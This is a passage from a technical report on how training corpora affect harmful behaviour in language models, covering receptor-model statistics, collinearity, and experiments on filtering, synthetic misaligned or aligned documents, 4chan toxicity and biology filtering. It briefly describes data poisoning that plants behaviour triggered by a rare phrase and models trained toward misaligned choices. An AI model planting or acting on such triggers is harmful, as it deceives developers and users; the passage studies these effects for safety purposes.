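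A second formula would then have to convert these probabilities into harm rates. It could follow the work of Li, Gu and Zhang, who used a logistic curve to predict scores on 14 benchmarks from losses on more than 200 sets of text, with small errors. But fitting such a curve for harm requires some models large enough to show the behaviour, and if only the largest models show it, nobody could afford to train enough of them.

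Post-training can also reverse a corpus's apparent effect on harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on web text and increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The models' writing became more toxic as the proportion of 4chan rose. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote, toxicity first fell as the proportion rose, and increased only at higher proportions. The researchers suggest that training on 4chan gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress.

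A regression on the unsteered models would have shown that replacing web text with 4chan raises the harm rate at every mixture weight. On the steered models, the same replacement would lower the harm rate at some weights and raise it at others. The pairwise term in Scheffé's formula could represent that curve, but only if the analyst gave every model the same post-training before testing it. The coefficients would then apply only to that post-training method, and a developer who changed it would have to estimate them again.

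## What can be identified when corpora resemble each other

A receptor model or a regression can reproduce its data almost perfectly without determining the division between two corpora. This can happen for three reasons: the corpora may have similar profiles, their weights may rise and fall together across the training runs an analyst compares, or the analyst may be asking for something that cannot be known when all the weights sum to one. Better measurements help with similar profiles, and better-chosen training runs help with weights that move together. Neither helps with the third problem, because one corpus can gain weight only if another loses it.

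### Similar profiles

Suppose 60% of the sentences in corpus A are formal and 40% informal, so its profile is (0.60, 0.40), and that corpus B's profile is (0.58, 0.42). An analyst finds that 59.0% of the sentences in a model's writing are formal. If all the writing resembles one corpus or the other, A's share is

(0.590 − 0.58) / (0.60 − 0.58) = 50%.

If the analyst had measured 59.5%, the share would have been 75%. Dividing by the gap of 0.02 multiplies any error by 50. If the profiles were (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the same error of half a percentage point would change the share by less than one percentage point.

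A's share is still identifiable because a perfect measurement would determine it, unlike under rotational ambiguity, where the profiles themselves are unknown. But the analyst would have to count about 242,000 independent sentences to reduce the share's standard error to five percentage points, compared with about 280 for the more distinct profiles. Counting more of the model's sentences also would not correct errors in the profiles. For example, if 60.5% of A's sentences are actually formal, the true share is 40%, not 50%.

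Singular values describe the same problem for any number of corpora and features. If the analyst solves for the amounts of A and B separately, as chemical mass balance (CMB) does, each singular value measures how far the features move per unit change in the amounts in a particular direction. When A and B increase together, the features move about as much as the amounts do, and the singular value is 1.02. When A increases and B decreases, the features hardly move, and the singular value is 0.02. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, about 52 here, is the condition number. For the more distinct profiles, it is 1.7.

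Estimating the amounts from the features requires dividing by the singular values, so the total of A and B is much more certain than either amount alone. If each feature has an independent standard error of one percentage point, the standard error is 1.4 points for the total and 36 points for each amount.

If the profiles are uncertain, the condition number is too. Moving each profile by one point could close the gap between A and B or double it. Watson and colleagues report that in 1989 Kim and Henry found this problem in most standard tests for collinearity, which treat the profiles as exact.

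### Evidence from air pollution

Watson and colleagues report that, in simulated air samples, sources with similar profiles typically receive large estimated contributions of opposite sign. The sum of these estimates stays very close to the true total unless the profiles are nearly identical.

In Javitz and colleagues' simulation of a city with ten sources, soil dust, coal-fired power stations and background particles from outside the city had similar profiles. When the fractions in the profiles varied by 25%, the average errors for these three were about 60%, 50% and 130%. The other sources had errors of about 30% even when the fractions varied by 50%.

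A third source can also make two otherwise separable sources hard to tell apart. Lowenthal, Chow and Watson (1992) found in *The effects of collinearity on the ability to determine aerosol contributions* that chemical mass balance (CMB) could distinguish diesel from petrol exhaust where vehicles were the main source of carbon. When the air also contained wood smoke, CMB could estimate only the combined contribution from motor vehicles.

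Three hypothetical corpora show how this can happen.

| Corpus | Slang | Dialogue | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum archive | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Fiction | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Web pages | 40% | 30% | 30% |

An analyst could easily separate any two of the forum, fiction and web corpora, but not all three together, because the web profile is exactly the average of the other two. Text that is all web pages therefore has the same composition as text that is half forum and half fiction. If a model's writing is 40% slang, 30% dialogue and 30% plain prose, the forum's share could be anything from zero to 50%.

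Some combinations of the shares are still certain. For example, the forum share plus half the web share is 50% in every solution. Statisticians call such a combination estimable, and *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) gives the formal condition. To check it, the analyst finds every change to the unknowns that would leave the data the same. A combination is estimable if none of these changes alters it. Here the only such change is to raise the forum and fiction shares by equal amounts and lower the web share by twice as much. The difference between the forum and fiction shares is therefore estimable, although neither share is estimable alone.

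### Testing which sources are estimable

Real profiles are rarely exact blends of one another, so in practice we need to measure how precisely the data determine each combination of sources. Ronald Henry devised a test for this in 1992, and the EPA's CMB software includes it. The program divides each species' equation by its combined measurement and profile error, then calculates the singular values. With this scaling, one divided by a singular value gives the standard error of one combination of sources, in micrograms per cubic metre.

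The analyst sets the largest acceptable standard error, and the combinations of sources within that limit span what Henry called the eligible space. The program represents each source as a vector of length one and measures the length of its projection onto this space. A source counts as estimable if that length is at least 0.95. The program also lists any estimable combinations of the remaining sources, with their standard errors.

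In the Welby sample from near Denver, all eleven sources passed because the limit on standard error was 20% of the measured mass, or 10.6 micrograms, and the least certain combination had a standard error of 4.2. But only ammonium nitrate contributed more than 10.6 micrograms, so a source could pass even if its uncertainty was larger than its contribution. A limit of 4 micrograms would have excluded one combination. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little guidance on setting the limit.

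The test would suit LLMSurgeon, which estimates a model's training mixture from the text the model generates, because LLMSurgeon also solves linear equations. An auditor could then report "web text, 82%" and state that the data don't allow a finer breakdown.

### C4 and Common Crawl

Luo and colleagues tried to separate two web datasets, C4 and Common Crawl, without such a test. They describe C4 as a filtered subset of Common Crawl. The table gives LLMSurgeon's overlap accuracy, the percentage of the weight it assigned correctly.

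| Model | C4 and Common Crawl separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 42.42% | 95.14% |
| LLaMA-65B | 42.52% | 94.26% |
| OLMo-1B | 19.52% | 94.46% |
| Amber-13B | 53.49% | 78.87% |

Web text makes up 81.6% of LLaMA-7B's mixture, so dividing it wrongly among its corpora could account for the whole 53-point fall. The total for web text might still have been accurate, as it was in the pollution simulations, but the scores don't show whether it was.

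An auditor might not notice the failure, because LLMSurgeon does not allow negative weights. In the example with corpora A and B, if the measurement were 60.5% formal sentences, CMB would report 125% for A and −25% for B, which is obviously wrong, while LLMSurgeon would report a plausible-looking 100% for A and 0% for B.

Performance also falls as the categories become finer. R², which here measures how well the estimated weights match the pattern of the true ones, is 0.99 for six broad corpora, 0.54 for 17 and 0.01 for 87 programming languages. Luo and colleagues point out that the average error for the languages is only 1.8 percentage points, but that is larger than the average weight, which is 1.1% across 87 languages.

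Similar profiles may not explain every poor result. Luo and colleagues attribute LLMSurgeon's low score on the GPT-2 model trained mostly on books to overlap between the corpora and a worse condition number. But they used the same classifier and confusion matrix for all three GPT-2 mixtures, so the condition number did not change. The model trained mostly on books may instead have generated text that did not resemble real books closely enough.

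### Weights that rise and fall together

A regression on training runs can compare two corpora whose text looks almost identical, because it doesn't use profiles. It does need the corpora's weights to vary independently across runs, and without that it can fail to separate even two corpora that have nothing in common.

Suppose a developer trains several models, varying the share of code from 10% to 50% and scaling the other corpora in proportion. If web pages start with 40 times the weight of a forum archive, they keep that ratio in every run. The developer can estimate the effect of replacing that blend with code, but can't distinguish the effect of forum posts from that of web pages, however many such models they train.

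Usually the weights are only partly tied together. The variance inflation factor measures how much this costs:

VIFᵢ = 1 / (1 − Rᵢ²).

Rᵢ² is the proportion of the variation in corpus i's weight that the other weights predict. The analyst has to leave out one corpus as a reference, because each weight in a full set can be predicted exactly from the others. If two corpora have weights with a correlation of 0.95 and the other weights are unrelated to them, the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − Rᵢ²), is about 10. The analyst then needs about ten times as many runs to estimate the two corpora's effects as precisely as with independent weights.

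Changing the mixtures in a few runs can be a much cheaper way to separate two corpora's effects than adding many runs. Suppose a forum archive and a fiction corpus each have a weight of zero in the same ten runs and 10% in another ten, with web pages filling the rest. Their effects are inseparable because their weights always match. If the developer changes two runs so that one has only the forum and one only the fiction, the correlation between the weights falls to 0.8 and the variance inflation factor to 2.8. With five runs for each of the four combinations of weights, the factor is 1, the lowest possible. An outside auditor who compares models that companies have already released can't adjust the mixtures, which the developers chose for other reasons.

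*Unveiling the optimal regression model for source apportionment of the oxidative potential* (Dinh Ngoc Thuy, Jaffrezo and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest evidence on how such regressions behave in practice. It examines the capacity of particles in French air to cause damaging oxidation in the lungs, which is closer to a harm rate than the mass of particles on a filter is. The researchers regressed this capacity on the contributions of eight to ten pollution sources at each of six sites. They compared eight regression techniques by repeatedly fitting each to 80% of the samples and predicting the rest.

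Only Nice had noticeable collinearity, with a variance inflation factor of 5.0 for traffic. Analysts usually call values from 5 to 10 moderate. The linear methods predicted almost equally well there, and all found that traffic had a strong effect. But for sources with small effects, such as dust, they disagreed even about whether the effect was positive or negative. Collinearity was not the only cause, because only some of the methods gave less influence to imprecise measurements. Dinh Ngoc Thuy and colleagues warn that a regression can predict well even when its coefficients are unreliable. Methods could easily disagree in the same way about whether a small forum archive increases or reduces a model's harmful tendencies.

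### Weights that sum to one

The third cause remains even if the developer chooses every mixture well and measures every outcome perfectly. For example, in the exponential mixing law that Ye and colleagues fitted, the developer can add the same number to every coefficient t and reduce k to match without changing any prediction.

In the earlier example, k is 2 and t is −2 for code and 0 for web pages, so code seems to lower the loss and web pages seem to have no effect. If we add 2 to both values of t and reduce k to 0.27, code seems to have no effect and web pages seem to raise the loss.

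This matters more when assigning blame. Suppose models trained only on web pages have a harm rate of 10%, models trained only on a forum archive have a rate of 30%, and the rate for mixtures changes linearly with the share of each corpus. A model trained on equal amounts of each then has a harm rate of 20%. The table shows three ways to divide that rate, in percentage points.

| What counts as the background | Background | Web pages | Forum archive | Total |
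|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on web pages | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Zero harm | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A model trained only on the forum | 30 | −10 | 0 | 20 |

Each row comes from a formula that correctly predicts the harm rate of every mixture of the two corpora. The forum's contribution is 10, 15 or 0 points, depending on what the analyst counts as the background. Under all three formulas, moving ten percentage points of weight from the forum to web pages lowers the harm rate by two points. CRAN's *Estimability Tools for Linear Models*, the manual for a statistics package, states the general rule that in such cases the predictions are unique even though the coefficients are not. Scheffé's formula for mixtures produces a single set of coefficients only because it follows the second row's convention of having no constant.

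A developer can avoid the constraint of a fixed token total by adding forum text without removing anything. But this also lengthens training, so the result combines the effect of the forum text with the effect of more training.

Reweighting corpora cannot reveal the effect of harmful documents that are equally common in all of them, just as it hardly changes the effect of the shared skills that Dai and Zheng describe. To measure the documents' effect, a developer has to filter them out.

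### Why CMB abandoned ridge regression

In the early 1980s, the EPA's CMB software offered ridge regression as a remedy for similar profiles. Ridge regression adds a penalty,

λ Σⱼ Sⱼ²,

to the sum of squared errors that the program minimises. Sⱼ is the contribution of source j, and the analyst chooses λ. Large contributions of opposite sign incur a large penalty, so the program prefers moderate ones that fit nearly as well.

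When corpora resemble each other, ridge regression can give estimates that look more sensible than those from ordinary least squares but may be wrong. Suppose 80% of a text comes from corpus A and 20% from corpus B. The proportions of formal and informal sentences are (0.60, 0.40) in A and (0.58, 0.42) in B, and the analyst measures them without error. Ordinary least squares recovers the 80% and 20% exactly. Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 gives 51% and 48%, yet reproduces the text's proportion of formal sentences to within about one percentage point.

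According to Watson and colleagues, Henry showed in 1982 that ridge regression is equivalent to changing the measured profiles until they are no longer similar. Adding two imaginary features that distinguish the sources has this effect in the example. The first makes up 10% of A and is absent from B, and the second makes up 10% of B and is absent from A. If the analyst records that the text contains neither feature, ordinary least squares gives exactly the ridge answer, 51% and 48%. Henry concluded that ridge estimates did not represent reality, and air-quality modellers stopped using the method.

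A later method has a similar weakness. In *Effects of collinearity, unknown source and removed factors on the NCPCRCMB receptor* (2013), Tian, Liu and colleagues tested a version of CMB that discards the combinations of sources the data barely determine and forbids negative contributions. On simulated data it was more stable than the EPA's program, but its results could be poor when two sources had very similar profiles and very different contributions. In the example with A and B, discarding the poorly determined combination splits the contribution about equally between them, whatever the true split is. That would be a serious error for a web crawl and a small forum archive with similar text.

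Ridge regression can still be useful for prediction. If the amounts of text from a forum archive and a fiction corpus have always risen and fallen together, ridge regression divides their joint effect about equally between the two corpora. The division may be wrong, but it doesn't harm predictions for new mixtures in which the two amounts still move together. Dinh Ngoc Thuy and colleagues found that versions of ridge regression had the smallest prediction errors, by a slight margin. A developer could therefore use ridge regression to compare mixtures like those already tested, but not to decide whether to delete the forum and keep the fiction.

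### Better features and merged sources

Watson and colleagues rank measuring more chemical species as the best remedy. They estimate that the usual measurements can separate about five to seven types of source. *Source apportionment of airborne particulate matter* (1996) describes a CMB model that, at four sites in southern California, used organic compounds to separate up to nine types of source that emit particles directly.

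New text features can help in the same way. If A and B also differed in a feature that made up 30% of one and 10% of the other, errors in that feature would be multiplied by 5 instead of 50. A feature found in only one corpus, such as a forum's signature line, would be a tracer, but Watson and colleagues warn that a tracer may not solve the problem if it is very rare and its amount varies a lot. Using a hundred independent features, each as weak as formality, would cut the random error tenfold. The gain from word frequencies would be smaller because they are not independent.

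Their second choice is to measure the profiles more precisely. Analysts can check in advance whether this is worthwhile by rerunning the program with smaller profile errors. If the sources become estimable, better profiles should help. Watson and colleagues also suggest estimating the total for similar sources and using other evidence to divide it. For a language model, that evidence might be a developer's published figures, and the division would be only as reliable as they are.

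Corpora that resemble each other can be merged into a single source, as some air-pollution analysts do with road dust and windblown soil. Merging works well for exposure shares, as the results for C4 and Common Crawl show. The exact proportions within the merged source hardly matter if the corpora's profiles are nearly the same.

Merging corpora is riskier when measuring harm, because similar text can have very different effects. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, insecure code made a model misbehave, but similar code presented as part of a security lesson did not. Merging the two datasets because they looked alike would hide this difference. Merging also limits what a regression on training runs can show. If web pages always had 40 times the weight of the forum archive, the merged coefficient describes the effect of a blend in those proportions and can't predict the effect of removing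 the forum alone.

### Documents that several corpora share

Corpora can also share documents. No feature of the text can show which corpus a shared document came from, because the copies are identical. An analyst with access to the training data can search for the copies directly.

Suppose a forum archive supplies 2% of the training tokens, and half of its text also appears once in the web crawl. The crawl's copies add another 1%, so forum text makes up 3% of the tokens. If the developer deletes the archive, a third of the forum tokens remain.

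Now suppose the developer runs a program that removes duplicates before training. If the program keeps the archive's copies, the archive's weight is about 2%, and deleting it removes all the forum text. If the program keeps the crawl's copies, the archive's weight is about 1%, and deleting it leaves half the forum text. The model trains on the same documents in both cases, so the archive's share depends on which copies the program happened to keep.

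An analyst can avoid this by treating the shared documents as a third source, alongside those found only in the archive and those found only in the crawl. But changing the weights of the two original corpora will not fully separate the three sources' effects, because those two weights determine the amounts of all three. The developer also has to train some models with the shared documents removed from both corpora.

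## Experiments that add, remove or replace a corpus

Researchers have seldom directly measured how training text affects harmful behaviour, because every comparison needs at least one more training run. Most who have done so changed a class of documents, such as discussion of AI or text about dangerous biology, rather than a whole named corpus. Their experiments still show that the same text can raise or lower the rate of harmful behaviour, depending on the rest of the training.

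### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues tested whether models learn misaligned behaviour from what people write about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary web text for the first model and web text with most discussion of AI removed by a keyword filter for the second. For the third and fourth, they supplemented the ordinary text with 5.5 billion tokens, about 1%, of synthetic articles, papers and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned one in the fourth's.

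The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind from each of 2,671 test questions. They generated none from the other 1,503 questions, so results on those questions show whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
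|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which was almost as large on the held-out questions. Models trained on them scored two to four points lower on average in tests of general ability, but this can't explain the result, because a model too weak to understand the questions would score about 50%. The evidence that misaligned documents do harm is weaker. They raised the rate by six points on the questions they were written for and not at all on the others. The standard errors of one to two points cover only changes in the wording and order of the answers, and Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so some of the six points could be chance variation between training runs.

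Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points. This is the net effect of removing neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as stories about villainous AIs, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of those stories. But the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and answered closer to random.

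More text did not always have more effect. In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and reliable AI companion. About 880 million tokens of these stories worked much less well than about 500 million tokens of the scenario documents. The researchers suggest this is because most of the words in a novel describe plot and scenery, but the scenario documents also resembled the test more closely.

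### Timing and post-training

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. These models received about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as the models that received it throughout. All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the rates on the questions with matching documents.

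| Change to the training text | Tokens changed | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 50 billion | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |
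| Aligned documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Before post-training, the misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points when they appeared throughout training and by 29 points when a tenth as many appeared at the end. Per token, the late documents had about 50 times the effect. Apportioning by token count would therefore rank the two exposures in the wrong order.

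Post-training reversed the effect of the misaligned documents, but only for the model trained on them throughout. That model ended at 27%, eight points below the unfiltered model. The models trained on the documents late ended about ten points above it. The reversal also appeared on the held-out questions and when the researchers prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one set of questions or one prompt, but it still comes from a single training run for each mixture.

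Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. They have no clear explanation for some of the training dynamics. For example, the misalignment rate of the model trained on misaligned documents throughout fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the rate of misaligned documents stayed the same.

The 4chan experiments by Li and colleagues support the idea that early exposure can help. The researchers trained two models on each mixture and used steering, among other methods, to reduce toxicity. The table compares the models trained without 4chan data and those trained with 10% 4chan data on Toxigen, the test of hateful language. The figures are toxicity scores from 0 to 100, not harm rates.

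| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of internal activity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on the 4chan text raised toxicity by 8 points when no method was used to reduce toxicity, but lowered it by 2 to 20 points, depending on the method, when one was used. After training on example conversations, the benefit of the 4chan text was so small that it might not appear in another pair of runs. The strongest steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's.

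Li and colleagues also tested whether 4chan text made the models harder to manipulate. They used a program that searches for wording to make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the program succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With 200 requests, a gap this size could easily arise by chance.

These reversals are a problem for anyone who apportions toxicity using a base model, meaning one without post-training. They could correctly attribute part of the base model's toxicity to 4chan, yet removing 4chan could make the released product more toxic.

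### Removing knowledge and removing a disposition

Filtering can be much more durable when the harm depends on knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that might help someone develop a weapon. Tice and colleagues later used the same study's unfiltered pretraining run as their baseline, so the two filters are easy to compare. The stricter biology filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and Tice and colleagues' AI filter removed 9.3%.

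O'Brien and colleagues tested models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. They had to adapt the standard test because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing. When they instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

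The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a harmful subject. It wore off quickly even when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of weapons.

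Filtering out toxic text doesn't seem to give the same protection. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that this is because facts are precise and come from few documents. A model trained without any text on how a particular virus spreads will probably not work it out from sport or cookery pages. A disposition to be abusive or to comply with any request doesn't depend on such details, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. The researchers present this as speculation, and the experiments behind it differ in their models and filters as well as in the type of harm.

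Researchers have also tried to counteract harmful text by adding other text. Adding aligned documents lowered misalignment more than filtering out AI discussion did. O'Brien and colleagues tried to counteract knowledge by rewriting biology papers to contain false information and mixing them into midtraining. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess answers from clues in the test. New examples can change a model's usual behaviour, but adding false statements is not a reliable way to remove knowledge.

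An analyst could therefore reasonably assign nearly all of a knowledge-based harm to a small set of documents, because little else in the training text can supply the same facts. But those documents may be spread over many named corpora, and the filters worked on individual documents, so the results don't show how much any one corpus contributed. The size of the removed text also doesn't measure the amount of dangerous knowledge. In midtraining, the keyword filter alone removed 9.4% of the documents, but adding a second program to check the flagged documents reduced that to 5.0%.

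The protection also disappears when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a relevant passage, so a model that can search the web might behave dangerously however carefully its developers filtered the training text.

### What replaces the removed text

The effect of the replacement text is easiest to see if the harm rate is a weighted average of the rates that each corpus would produce alone. Removing corpus k and filling the gap with text r then changes the harm rate by

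Δh = wₖ(bᵣ − bₖ),

where wₖ is the weight of the removed corpus, bₖ is the harm rate of a model trained on it alone, and bᵣ is the rate for the replacement. If a forum archive has a weight of 10% and a rate of 30%, replacing it with text that has a rate of 10% lowers the model's harm rate by two points. Replacing it with text that has a rate of 40% raises the harm rate by one point. The experiment measures a difference between two texts and can't reveal bₖ on its own.

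Tice and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text to make up for what they had removed, so their 14-point reduction measures the effect of replacing discussion of AI with repeated general web pages. Different replacement text could have given a very different result, since the filtered model's rate fell to 4% when they also added the aligned documents.

Filler on the same subject gives a more specific comparison. For one of their midtraining mixtures, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the dangerous biology with documents that the keyword filter had flagged but the second program judged safe, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. If they had used general web pages, a fall in the model's biology score might have come partly from training on less science. The choice of filler should depend on the decision the experiment is meant to inform, so a developer who would replace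 the removed text with more web pages should test web pages, even if the comparison is less specific.

Li and colleagues added 4chan text to a constant amount of clean text, so they needed no filler, but their models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. The effect might differ if 4chan text replaced web pages instead.

### Swapping the whole corpus

*MixtureVitae* compares the safety of models trained on completely different text. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens from one of four datasets, with no post-training. The model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, did worst on Toxigen and best on AdvBench, while the model trained on the MixtureVitae dataset did best on Toxigen and worst on Do-Not-Answer.

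So no dataset was the safest overall, and someone who chose one by its toxicity score could end up with a model that complied more often with dangerous requests. Some of the disagreement may arise because one classifier scored the Toxigen responses and another scored those in the other two tests. Differences in instruction-following ability probably don't explain the AdvBench results. The model trained on Nemotron-HQ-CC, a set of web pages, scored lowest on an instruction-following test but gave harmful responses to 85.8% of the AdvBench prompts, compared with 70.6% for the model trained on Common Corpus.

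Swapping one whole corpus for another helps in choosing between datasets, but it can't show which part of a dataset caused the difference. *MixtureVitae* reports a more informative experiment on ability, in which removing the instruction and mathematics data cut the score on a set of arithmetic problems from 47% to 3%, while removing the web pages cut it only to 41%. The published safety tests cover only the complete datasets, so they don't show whether the same instruction data also made the model more willing to answer dangerous questions.

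### How harm changes with the dose

Comparing a model trained with some text to one trained without it gives only two points on the curve relating the amount of that text to harm. A developer needs to know the curve's shape between those points to forecast the effect of removing half of the text. Dividing harm in proportion to token counts assumes a straight line, as proportional rollback does for air pollution.

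*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured this curve for post-training. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on successive versions of a dataset of 6,000 medical questions. Each version replaced more of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The dataset's size and subject stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of harmful advice relative to correct advice.

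Kaplan then tested whether the model would decline unnecessary resources, access or influence for itself, using 30 questions unrelated to the medical training, each in six wordings. The table shows how much less often the model declined, in percentage points, than the version trained only on correct answers. The last column shows the values expected with reasoning switched off, based on a straight line through the 100% result.

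| Harmful share of the answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Straight line, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 38.6 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

With reasoning off, making a quarter of the answers harmful did less than half the damage expected if damage rose in proportion to the share of harmful answers. That result is uncertain, because the test could reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more. With reasoning on, the same models showed no detectable change until at least three-quarters of the answers were harmful. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide some of the change, so the content of the reasoning may not fully explain the difference. The harmful answers in the 75% dataset would therefore get almost no share of the harm with reasoning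 on and a large share with reasoning off, although the model's parameters were identical.

The measured effect of a dataset also depends on the baseline. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%. The harmful dataset lowered refusals by 25 points compared with no further training, but by only 16 points compared with training on correct advice. Kaplan notes that the fall from 87% to 79% could be due to chance.

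In pretraining, a small amount of unsafe data can do more damage than a linear relationship would predict. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on datasets with different numbers of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual images. They tested each model with 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to produce unsafe images.

| Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
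|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1.0 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 1.0 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe images mattered much more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in the large dataset and 26.2% in the small one. At a share of 9.6%, having almost nine times as many unsafe images made hardly any difference. However, every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a higher share was also trained on unsafe images more often. To separate these effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with a share of 0.6% for twice as long, and its unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. This supports using a corpus's mixture weight instead of its raw size,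 at least for datasets of a million images or more. In a dataset of 100,000 images, a share of just 1.2% gave 23.5% unsafe output.

But the harm was far from proportional to the weight. Reducing the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5.0% lowered unsafe output by 0.9 points, compared with the 4.7 expected under proportional rollback, but removing the last 1.2% lowered it by 4 points. A developer who removed half of the unsafe images and saw little improvement might wrongly conclude that the images hardly mattered.

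About four-fifths of the unsafe output at the original 1.2% also remained after the researchers removed every image their main classifier had flagged. Removing images that any of four classifiers flagged still left 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model can combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. Dividing all the unsafe output among the unsafe training images would therefore overstate their effect about fivefold. Those images had no measurable effect on harmless prompts, where about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data.

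The mix of unsafe images mattered too. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original dataset but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4 points the unsafe images added. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Language models may respond differently, but these results are a reason not to assume that all harmful tokens are equally harmful.

The harm done by deliberately planted text can be nearly independent of its weight in the training data. Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Tice and colleagues, found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents as the training set grows. If 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each were enough, they would have about the same impact at 0.0005% of a training set of 100 billion tokens as at 0.00005% of one with a trillion.

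Planted text may behave differently from ordinary unsafe images because less of the training data counteracts it. An image model trains on many safe pictures that match the same kinds of prompt as the unsafe ones. But if an attacker trains a language model to misbehave in response to a rare phrase, the rest of the training text may contain nothing that teaches it to respond differently. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a corpus as harmless just because its weight is tiny.

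## Summing document-level attribution scores by corpus

Retraining a model without each corpus in turn takes a lot of compute, and doing the same for each document is infeasible. Training data attribution instead uses one trained model to estimate how much each document affects a behaviour. An analyst can then add up the estimates within each corpus. The scores identify influential documents fairly well, but their totals poorly predict the effect of removing a whole corpus.

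### The effect of one document

Most of these methods build on influence functions, which Frank Hampel introduced in statistics in 1974 and Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Suppose a developer slightly increases the weight of one document, zₘ, in the training loss and retrains the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the rate at which a behaviour φ would change as

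dφ/dwₘ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, zₘ).

- wₘ is the weight of the document, normally 1, and θ* stands for the trained model's parameters, which the formula assumes are at a minimum of the training loss.
- ∇ℓ(θ*, zₘ) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It points towards parameters that predict the document worse, so training on the document pushes the other way, which accounts for the minus sign.
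- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist each change to the parameters, and its inverse converts the document's push into an actual shift.
- ∇φ(θ*) measures how the behaviour responds to a shift in each parameter.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, with ∇φ = 3, H = 4 and ∇ℓ = −0.02. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−0.02) = 0.015. Removing the document takes its weight from 1 to 0, so the formula predicts that φ will fall by 0.015.

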